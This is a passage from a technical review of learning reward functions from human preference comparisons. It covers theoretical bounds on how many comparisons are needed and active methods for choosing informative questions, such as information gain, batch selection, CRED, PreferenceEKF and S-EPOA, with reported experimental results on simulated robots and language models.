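Zhan and colleagues avoid this growth by changing the question. The person sees one state and two possible actions, and prefers the first with probability

σ(A*(s, a₁) − A*(s, a₂))

The advantage A*(s, a) is how much expected total reward changes if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts optimally, instead of acting optimally from the start. The exponent in the upper bound is then B_adv instead of r_max, where B_adv is the most that one wrong action can reduce expected total reward.

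This can be a large improvement if mistakes are easy to correct. Suppose moving the plate the wrong way for one step loses two steps' worth of reward, or 0.2 points. The squared factor is then about 16 however long the task lasts, instead of 490 million. But if a single bad torque can drop the plate, one action can lose nearly all the reward available in the run, and most of the improvement disappears.

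The question is also much harder to answer, because the person has to imagine the best possible continuation after each action and judge which would earn more reward. Christiano and colleagues had instead told their contractors to judge only what happened in the clip. If a robot arm's seven torques are set 20 times a second, few people could say which of two settings would lead to more reward. The algorithm also needs a separate set of answers for every time step.

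### Replacing the opponent

The same exponential appears in upper bounds for language models, and some researchers had conjectured that it was unavoidable. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, disproved this for learners that can keep asking new questions. They start from an approximate relation:

error in the reward ≈ error in the preference probability / σ′(Δ)

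If a learner always compares its new responses with those of a weak starting model, the new responses nearly always win, whether they are excellent or mediocre. The slope σ′(Δ) is then tiny, so the comparisons no longer help the learner improve.

In each stage, the SE-POPO algorithm trains a policy against a fixed opponent, then makes that policy the opponent for the next stage. While the opponent is much worse than the best policy, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount. After about R_max stages, where R_max is the range of possible rewards, the opponent is therefore good enough for comparisons with it to be informative.

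The resulting upper bound grows as d × R_max⁷/ε². This disproves the conjecture, but it is a poor guide to how many questions a real system needs. Ignoring constants, R_max⁷ is larger than e^(R_max) until R_max reaches about 21. The proof also covers only single responses and assumes that the preference probability is a linear function of known features. In a test on an eight-billion-parameter language model, with another model as judge, SE-POPO won 73.3 per cent of comparisons on new prompts and a standard method won 72.4 per cent.

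Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, reach a similar conclusion for a learner that repeatedly picks two options and is told which is better. They bound the reward it loses by not always picking the best option. The main term of the bound grows with the square root of the number of comparisons and depends on the slope at the best choice. Once the learner has found good options, it compares them with one another, and the answers to those comparisons are far from saturated. They conclude that preferences are as statistically efficient as direct observations of the reward.

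Their κ still multiplies a second term in the bound, which matters less as the number of questions grows. But for rewards between −5 and 5, κ is above 22,000, so this term could be the larger one for an engineer with 700 answers. The result is more encouraging for a website with millions of users.

A large gap remains between what researchers have proved sufficient and what they have proved necessary. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, the main term of the upper bound is at most 1/(8σ′(B)) times the corresponding lower bound, where B is the largest reward difference between the options in any pair. This factor is 19 for B = 5 and about 2,750 for B = 10.

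### When totals are enough

Credit assignment is a separate difficulty when the learner has only a fixed set of recorded runs. Suppose the recorded policy chose left or right with equal probability at each of 100 steps, and the learner is considering a policy that always goes left. At any given step, about half the recorded runs go left, but the chance that a run goes left at every step is one in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰. A small dataset may be enough if the learner needs only states and actions similar to the new policy's, but it would never have enough data if it needed runs that resemble the policy's complete trajectories.

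Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that covering the states and actions is enough. They measure coverage by C, the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy does. In the coin-tossing example, C is 2 if the state records only the time step. When each run has a numerical score for its total reward, the number of runs needed grows as T³C/ε².

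The argument relies on different runs passing through the same states. Suppose the learned reward is one point too high before the gripper reaches the rack and one point too low afterwards. The two errors cancel in any run that contains both. But if other recorded runs reach the same position without the first error, their totals will be wrong by a point and the learner can correct the reward. Errors go unnoticed only if they add up to nearly the same amount along every common way of reaching a state. Such errors are close to potential-based shaping, which does not change the best policy.

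Jia and colleagues describe learning from total rewards as no harder than learning from a separate reward for each step, up to powers of the horizon T, the number of steps. These factors can be large, since T³ is a million when T is 100.

Their version for comparisons multiplies the error by exp(2V_max), where V_max is the largest total reward. Jia and colleagues call this exponential a fundamental characteristic of the Bradley–Terry model and note that it appears throughout earlier work. However, the earlier results they cite for this are upper bounds, which do not prove that the exponential is necessary. A learner with fixed data cannot use SE-POPO's remedy because it cannot replace a weak opponent. If every recorded pair differs by 5 points or more, the learner has only saturated answers to learn from. A dataset that includes pairs of very different runs with similar total rewards could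 be much more informative than the worst case.

### When totals are not enough

Two years earlier, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023) had proved an apparently opposite result in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their lower bounds show that good coverage of states and actions is not enough, however many comparisons the learner has. The learner needs coverage of whole trajectories.

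Suppose the recordings contain only two-move runs, left–right and right–left, in equal numbers. At each step, each move appears in half the runs, so every state and action is well covered. People judge the two kinds of run equally good, as they would if either left or right were better by one point at both steps. The best run is left–left in the first case and right–right in the second, and more comparisons of the same recordings can't show which case is true.

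The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about the data. Jia and colleagues assume that a single policy produced the recordings by choosing each action from the current state alone. If the state does not record the first move, such a policy would sometimes have produced left–left and right–right as well, and one comparison between those would have helped. Zhan and colleagues allow any distribution of trajectories. Real datasets can easily resemble theirs, for example when they mix recordings from two controllers, one that always goes left–right and one that always goes right–left.

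A learner that can try new behaviour avoids this problem but may face another. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that explore and receive only the total reward of each run. Its upper bound grows as CT³/ε², where C now measures how well one ideal dataset could cover every policy under consideration. A bound of the same form holds for comparisons, but it omits a constant that depends on how sharply the judge responds to differences in reward, and this omission may hide the effect of saturation.

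They also prove that learning from total rewards can be fundamentally worse than learning from a separate reward for each step. Their lower bound uses a family of two-step problems with known dynamics and a reward that depends on d features. An existing algorithm solves any of these problems in about d²/ε² runs when it receives a reward for each step, but every algorithm that receives only the total needs a number of runs that grows exponentially with d. Since these problems have only two steps, long tasks are not the only source of difficulty.

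This matters for continuous control, where C can be very large. On the ten-bin grid, the arm has ten million actions in every state. If the learner considers every possible policy, no dataset can cover them all with a C below ten million. The favourable bound is then of little use, and the learner has to rely on structure in the reward. The two-step problems show that such structure is not always enough.

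### What a fixed number of comparisons can buy

Comparisons cannot help a learner choose behaviour unlike anything people have seen. If a robot's starting policy performs the best motion once in a million runs, people will probably never compare that motion with another. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes earlier proofs that even a learner able to ask new questions can need exponentially many of them. Those proofs use a similar example with two actions. The paper adds a lower bound, in terms of coverage and dimension, for every method that relies on comparisons sampled from a fixed starting policy. SE-POPO's polynomial bound is consistent with these results because it assumes that the best policy is not too far from the starting one.

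Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, calculate how much reward M comparisons can buy under any algorithm. In their model, the possible responses of a language model have independent, normally distributed rewards with standard deviation s. A prompt makes a random fraction p of the responses relevant. The new policy may differ from the starting one by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of at most K. Its expected gain is then at most

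s × √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The part with M has a short proof. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the learner knows nothing about the rest. The best it can do is choose the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of N normal values with standard deviation s is at most s√(2 log N) above their mean. If every response is relevant, 700 comparisons can raise the expected reward by at most 3.8 standard deviations, and 70,000 can raise it by at most 4.9.

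This limit would be the same if people gave an exact score to every response they saw, instead of one-bit answers about pairs. With M comparisons, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) responses and compare every pair once, so 700 comparisons would cover about 37 responses. For large M, this achieves at least 1/√2, or about 71 per cent, of the limit. In their model, restricting people to two-way answers therefore loses at most about 30 per cent of the possible gain, and the shortage of different responses is the greater obstacle.

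The model assumes that judging one response gives no information about another. Robot motions share features such as speed and distance, so a learned reward can apply to motions that nobody has compared, and the limit does not carry over directly to them. Reward models for text can generalise too, but the formula still fitted well when Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to answer up to 300,000 comparisons and trained smaller models on the answers. Growth in proportion to √(log M) explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the results.

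The formula also gives a rough limit on how far to train a policy. With 700 comparisons and every response relevant, log(1 + 2pM) is about 7. Letting the policy diverge beyond this value does not raise the upper bound on its true reward, and gives it more room to exploit errors in the learned reward.

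## 2017–2026: ways to learn more from each question

On one of Wilson and colleagues' tasks in 2012, the learner learned as much from 50 chosen questions as from 500 random ones. In 2017, Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues had the learner construct each pair of trajectories from scratch. It searched over all the actions in both trajectories to find the pair for which the answer would rule out the most candidate rewards.

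### Removing candidate rewards

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, restate the 2017 rule and build on it. The reward is a weighted sum of a few hand-made features, and the learner represents its belief about the weights w by 1,000 samples. After each answer, every sample keeps a share of its probability equal to the chance it gave that answer. The volume removed is the average share lost. Since the learner cannot know the answer in advance, it works out the loss for each of the two possible answers and looks for the question that

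maximises min{E[1 − P(first preferred | w)], E[1 − P(second preferred | w)]}

If 900 samples strongly favour one clip and 100 the other, the person's answer is guaranteed to remove only about 10 per cent of the volume. If the samples split evenly, either answer removes half. Sadigh and colleagues proved that choosing the best question at each step removes at least 90 per cent as much volume as the best possible strategy, provided it asks 2.3 times as many questions.

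However, a question can remove volume without providing information. Under the Bradley–Terry model the two expectations add up to 1, so any question whose two answers are predicted to be equally likely gets the highest possible score. This includes a comparison of two identical clips, even though either answer halves the weight of every candidate and leaves their proportions unchanged. To speed up sampling, the researchers replaced the logistic function with min(1, exp(Δ)), where Δ is the reward difference in favour of the chosen clip. A learner that also uses this approximation to score questions avoids the worst of the problem. The table shows the case of two equally likely rewards that favour opposite clips by the same amount.

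| Reward difference | Volume removed, logistic | Volume removed, approximation | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 0.94 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 32% | 0.16 bits |
| 0.1 | 50% | 5% | 0.002 bits |

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık et al., 2020) proposed choosing the question with the highest information gain. A question that the person could only answer at random scores zero, so the rule favours questions that are easy for the person to answer but whose answers are hard for the learner to predict. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* (Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh, 2024) reports that information gain gave consistently better results than volume removal, and adopts it.

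### Ten questions at a time

In the 2018 experiments, constructing a single question took between 79 and 189 seconds, depending on the task. A person answering 60 questions about driving would have spent 79 minutes waiting. Participants in an earlier study had complained about how slow the process was.

Bıyık and Sadigh drew 500,000 random pairs of trajectories in advance and chose questions from this pool ten at a time, so the learner had to update its belief only once per batch. These two changes cut the time to between four and six seconds per question. But the learner must choose the tenth question in a batch without the first nine answers, and if it takes the ten highest-scoring pairs, the questions may be nearly identical.

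Finding the exact best batch is impractical because even the 200 most promising questions can form about 2 × 10¹⁶ different batches of ten. The best shortcut of 2018, successive elimination, starts with those 200 and repeatedly discards the less informative of the two most similar questions until ten remain. Two questions are similar if their differences in features, δ, are nearly the same.

The 2024 method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution that favours varied sets. For a batch of two questions with information gains q₁ and q₂ and similarity S between 0 and 1, the score is

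q₁² q₂² (1 − S²)

A pair of near-duplicate questions that would each yield 0.5 bits and have a similarity of 0.95 scores 0.006. A pair that would yield 0.5 and 0.3 bits and has a similarity of 0.2 scores 0.022, so the learner chooses the second pair. For larger batches, the score is the determinant of a matrix built from the same quantities, and the learner adds one question at a time.

Biyik and colleagues tested this on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions for each and a program that always answered correctly. The new method learned the weights fastest on every task except landing a spacecraft, where successive elimination was fastest. Both papers show the saving in questions only as learning curves, not as a single number. In the 2018 tests, on an artificial system designed to make the search easy, constructing questions one at a time required the fewest questions and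 random selection the most, with batches in between. On two of the more realistic tasks, the one-at-a-time method did poorly because its search settled on inferior pairs.

Ten people also answered 150 questions each about driving and another 150 about tossing an object into a basket. Judged by eye, about 70 answers were enough for safe, sensible driving and about 100 for tossing. One participant preferred a collision to leaving the road. Both numbers are far below the 700 answers that Christiano and colleagues used for each robot, but the learner had only four weights to find, and the features already described what mattered. The study did not include random questions, so it does not show how many answers were saved by selecting the questions.

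### Why neural rewards are harder

The learner needs samples from its belief about the reward to calculate information gain. A thousand samples can cover four weights well, but a small neural network with 17 inputs and two layers of 64 units has 5,377 parameters. Even a simple Gaussian belief about them needs a covariance matrix with 29 million entries. Christiano and colleagues avoided this by training three networks, which amounts to three samples.

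Searching for a pair of trajectories also gets harder as the robot and the task become more complex. For five seconds of motion by the seven-joint arm, the learner would have to choose a starting state and 1,400 torques, 700 for each trajectory. Information gain has many local peaks as a function of these numbers, so the search can stop at a poor question. For the arm of the mobile robot Fetch, Biyik and colleagues could not construct questions one at a time quickly enough to be practical. Choosing from a pool avoids the search, but limits the learner to questions about behaviour already in the pool.

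### Questions from a planner

Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, get varied trajectories at no extra cost from a robot's planner. The robot first explores and trains a network to predict the next state from the current state and action. To choose each action, the planner then

1. draws many action sequences from a Gaussian distribution;
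2. predicts where each would lead and adds up the learned reward;
3. fits a new Gaussian to the best sequences and repeats.

Liu and colleagues save some trajectories from every round, including the early rounds that produce mostly poor ones, because the good trajectories from the last round may be too alike for a person to compare. The learner then picks the pairs with the highest information gain. The person judges predicted motions, so the robot never has to carry out a dangerous one to ask about it.

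In experiments, this method learned complex tasks with less interaction with the environment than earlier preference-learning methods. This reduces robot time, which is separate from the number of questions. The robot also needs data to learn its dynamics model, but it can reuse that model for many users.

### Trajectories for rival rewards

*CRED* replaces the search over two trajectories with ordinary planning problems. The learner samples many weight vectors from its belief, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and finds the best trajectory under each. It then calculates the information gain for every pair of trajectories and asks about the pair with the highest gain. Ten weight vectors would require solving ten planning problems and give 45 possible questions. Because each trajectory is the best for some plausible reward, the two in a question usually differ in ways that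 help distinguish between rewards.

The environment can limit what such a question reveals. If every short route on a map is paved, comparing sensible routes won't show how much a customer minds a delivery robot crossing grass. CRED therefore also changes the environment in simulation. An outer search adjusts the types of terrain, the positions of objects on a table or the strength of the wind, and keeps the environment in which the best question is most informative. CRED has to solve new planning problems for every environment it tries, and the paper lists this computation as a limitation.

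With ten simulated users per task, the correlation between CRED's learned rewards and the true rewards reached 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivery. On the coffee task, the correlation passed 0.95 after about ten questions. A baseline that asked about trajectories from the current best policy levelled off at about 0.6. Both parts of CRED contributed to its results, but on the delivery task, choosing among random motions in randomly altered environments did at least as well.

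In one study, 25 people each answered six questions per task and method. The table gives the median correlations between learned and true rewards.

| Method | Coffee | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random motions, random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Motions from the current best policy | 0.51 | 0.38 |

The difference between the first two rows was statistically significant for delivery but not for coffee. Participants also found CRED's questions easier to answer than either alternative's. Random motions often don't reach the goal, and a person may find such motions confusing even though a program can score them easily.

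The researchers told participants what to prefer, for example that the coffee should not pass over electronics. This gave the study a correct answer to measure against, but it didn't test how hard it is for people to work out their own preferences. The method based on random motions also picked its pairs by information gain, so the study measured the effect of using different trajectories, not the benefit of selecting pairs this way.

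### A belief about 200 numbers

CRED still needs hand-made features. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, make sampling practical for a neural network by letting it vary in only 200 directions. They write its parameters as

θ = Az + θ*

where θ* is a network trained on eight answered questions, z is a list of 200 numbers and A is a fixed matrix. To find A, they record the network's parameters 200 times during this first training and extract the directions in which they varied most. The covariance matrix then has 40,000 entries instead of 29 million.

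Their method, PreferenceEKF, updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter treats each answer as a measurement. With y equal to 1 if the person prefers the first clip and 0 otherwise, P the predicted probability of that choice, and μ and Σ the mean and covariance of the belief about z, the update is

μ ← μ + K(y − P), with K = ΣHᵀ / (HΣHᵀ + v)

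Here H is the derivative of P with respect to z, and v is the assumed variance of the noise in the answers. Suppose the learner has only one number to learn, and its variance and v are both 0.07. If the learner considers the clips equally good and the difference in their rewards changes by 4 for each unit of z, then H = 0.25 × 4 = 1 and K = 0.5. When the person prefers the first clip, the estimate moves by 0.25 and its variance halves.

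H contains the slope of the logistic function, so it is close to zero when the learner predicts a strong preference for one clip. A surprising answer then changes the belief very little. This protects the reward from accidental key presses but also makes confident mistakes slow to correct.

The filter uses each answer once, whereas the rival methods retrain on all the answers after every question. An experiment took 12 minutes with PreferenceEKF and 780 minutes with a method that samples the network's last layer by a long random walk. PreferenceEKF was also about five times as fast as training five separate networks. On 12 simulated tasks with 60 questions each, it predicted held-out preferences better than three of its four rivals and about as well as the random-walk method. A program answered the questions and got roughly 5 to 15 per cent of them wrong.

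Restricting the network to 200 directions could exclude the true reward, especially when only eight answers determine those directions. Zhou and Biyik found that random directions, which need no initial answers, worked as well or better once there were enough of them.

### Clips that look alike

All these selection rules depend on a model of how people answer. *S-EPOA* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2024) measured how often people choose the clip with the higher true reward, using 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and 60 answers for each size of reward difference. The smaller the difference, the more often the answers were wrong. The researchers answered the questions themselves and knew the tasks well, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would err.

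Under the Bradley–Terry model, such errors still help the learner estimate the size of the difference. Mu and colleagues instead assume a simulated teacher that answers at random when the total rewards of the runs containing the two clips differ by less than a set fraction of the recent average. Those random answers contain no information. Whether a learner should ask about near-ties therefore depends on which model is closer to how people behave.

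Mu and colleagues argue that choosing questions by ensemble disagreement favors pairs of clips with nearly equal rewards. The logistic function is steepest at zero, so the same error in the predicted rewards changes the predicted preference most when the clips are equally good. Their proof assumes that each network's errors on the two clips are independent. If the clips look almost the same, a network's errors on them would be almost the same too and largely cancel. The argument is more convincing for clips that look different but have similar rewards, which may be just as hard for a person to judge.

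Their remedy begins before any questions. The robot practises without a reward and learns a range of skills, each labelled by a list of numbers z, while a bonus encourages different labels to produce different behaviour. The learner then compares clips from two skills and scores each question by

(1 + difference in predicted reward between the skills) × (1 + disagreement between the networks)

with both quantities rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A near-tie with maximum disagreement scores 1 × 2 = 2, while a question with 0.6 on both measures scores 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56.

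The table shows the share of questions that the simulated teacher could answer better than chance. The teacher answered at random when the difference in reward was less than 30 per cent of the average reward.

| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged cheetah, running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged walker, running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 36% | 38% |
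| Four-legged robot, running | 25% | 29% |

The gain is large for the two-legged bodies and small for the four-legged one. S-EPOA's policy scored 444 with 500 questions, while SURF, an earlier method, scored 438 with 1,000. This suggests that S-EPOA could halve the number of questions needed, though the scores varied widely between runs. With 2,000 questions, S-EPOA scored 507 and SURF scored 488.

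Some of this advantage comes from practice rather than better questions. S-EPOA used between 500,000 and a million simulation steps to learn skills, while PEBBLE, the method on which several of its rivals are based, used 9,000 steps for preliminary exploration. Learning skills first also improved results when the learner then chose its questions by disagreement. S-EPOA did better on the four-legged running task even with a teacher that never made mistakes, so avoiding wrong answers cannot fully explain its advantage.

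In a second test, the researchers again answered the questions themselves, and they made fewer mistakes on S-EPOA's questions than on those of three other methods. But a question that everyone answers correctly may be one whose answer the learner can already predict. The score includes the disagreement term to avoid such questions.

### Getting more than a choice between two clips

People can also give richer answers than a choice between two clips, but learning from each kind requires a further assumption about the person.

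Demonstrations can supply a starting belief, which comparisons then refine. With D for the demonstrations and independent answers, the belief becomes

P(w | D, answers) ∝ P(w) × P(D | w) × P(answer 1 | w) × P(answer 2 | w) × …

The extra information comes from assuming that the demonstrator was pursuing the same reward as the person answering, and was attending to every part of that reward. In the maximum-entropy model, P(D | w) also reintroduces the partition function.

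Liu and colleagues generate comparisons from demonstrations without asking a person to judge them. They train a policy to copy the demonstrations, run it in the learned dynamics model with increasing amounts of random action, and assume that it behaves better with less randomness. They use these rankings to start training the reward network before the first question. The assumption is reasonable if the demonstrator is competent, but where the demonstrator did no better than chance, adding randomness would not make the behaviour worse.

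Ranking several trajectories at once provides more information per clip. Four clips have 24 possible orders, so a full ranking can carry up to log₂ 24 = 4.6 bits, or 1.15 bits per clip watched. A comparison carries at most half a bit per clip. The usual extension of Bradley–Terry, the Plackett–Luce model, treats a ranking as a series of choices. The person picks the best clip, then the best of those left, and so on. For clips with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of the correct order is

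e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

This assumes that the person applies the same standard throughout and that the other clips on display do not affect how they compare any two. If they rank the middle clips carelessly, the ranking will provide less information than the model assumes, and the learner will become overconfident.

A learner's question can also specify which feature it is about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, consider a person who teaches a robot to carry coffee and keeps the cup well away from a laptop, but pays little attention to its distance from people. Such demonstrations mislead a learner that treats every feature as equally well taught. An earlier method from the same group uses variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person neglected, and a language model identifies those irrelevant to the task.

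Merker and colleagues then edit a Gaussian belief about the weights. They keep what the demonstrations taught about the laptop, remove everything they suggested about people, and hold the weight on irrelevant objects, such as an apple, close to zero. Information gain now leads the learner to ask about distance to people, because that is where its uncertainty lies. The robot also tells the person to concentrate on this feature. The answer model includes only the named features:

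P(first preferred) = σ(Σ βₗ wₗ δₗ)

where δₗ is the difference between the clips in feature l, and βₗ is zero for every feature the robot did not mention. The extra information comes from assuming that the person really does ignore the rest. If the clip that stays further from people also passes over the laptop, an obedient person will still choose it. A learner that assumed full attention would wrongly conclude that the laptop matters less.

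In simulation, the edited belief earned 13 per cent more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11 per cent more after ten. Naming the feature worked less well. When the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, it helped at first, but performance declined with further questions. The answers kept narrowing down the weight on that feature but gave no information about how to balance it against the others.

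Twelve people then answered ten questions per task under each of four conditions. Here both changes improved the learned reward, and their combined effect was larger than the sum of their separate effects. The simulated user could weigh four features at once, so telling it to ignore three only removed information. A real person may not be able to do this, and would then lose less by concentrating on one. The explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, although participants did not clearly prefer them, and one said they liked balancing the features themselves.

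The study's conditions were favourable because the researchers told participants the four objectives and gave the learner the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the learner had to detect these features itself, and it sometimes mistook a well-taught feature for a neglected one and discarded useful information.

### Chosen questions against random ones

Choosing questions does not always work better than asking them at random. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues found that selecting questions by ensemble disagreement did worse than random selection on some tasks. Zhou and Biyik compared questions chosen by information gain with random ones for five ways of representing uncertainty, using simulated answers. They measured how well each learner predicted preferences over the whole run of 60 questions. The table gives the improvement over random questions.

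| Learner | Improvement | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate networks | 0.12 | below 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Random walk over the last layer | 0.03 | below 0.001 |
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Dropout | −0.02 | 0.825 |

Dropout gets its samples by switching off random parts of a single network. Choosing questions helped the five separate networks considerably, but PreferenceEKF did about as well with random questions as with chosen ones. PreferenceEKF was 0.05 ahead of the five networks when both chose their questions, and these figures suggest it would still be about 0.04 ahead if only the five networks chose theirs. For PreferenceEKF, how it learned from the answers mattered more than which questions it asked.

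Other selection rules did worse. Neither PreferenceEKF nor the random-walk method did better when it chose questions by disagreement or by the unpredictability of the answer than when it chose them at random. On two tasks, a hand twirling a pen and a large maze, choosing by disagreement made PreferenceEKF much worse. On three tasks with camera images, information gain looked better than random selection overall, but the result varied from task to task.

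Selection helps most when most random questions are uninformative, as in Wilson and colleagues' hill-climbing task. Zhou and Biyik drew their questions from recordings that often mixed good and bad behaviour, so a random pair may already have been quite informative. Selection also relies on the learner's estimate of its uncertainty. If that estimate is poor, selection can concentrate questions on the wrong part of the reward, whereas random questions at least cover the whole pool.

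Zhou and Biyik trained policies on the rewards from all five learners, and the policies performed about equally well, even though PreferenceEKF and dropout differed by 0.25 in how well they predicted preferences. The policies were trained on fixed recordings, some from experts, where a policy can do well with a poor reward by staying close to the recorded behaviour. Performance might differ more if the robot practised freely.

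There is even less evidence that choosing questions helps when people answer them. The studies of CRED and of named features compared different ways of choosing or presenting questions, the driving and tossing study tested only one method, and Mu and colleagues measured how often their own answers were correct. Only Zhou and Biyik compared chosen questions with random ones using human answers, which came from an existing crowd-sourced collection. None of the five learners did better with chosen questions, and none predicted the answers well. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the crowd's preferences conflicted, which a method designed for one person cannot represent. Repeating the comparison with one person's answers would test that explanation.
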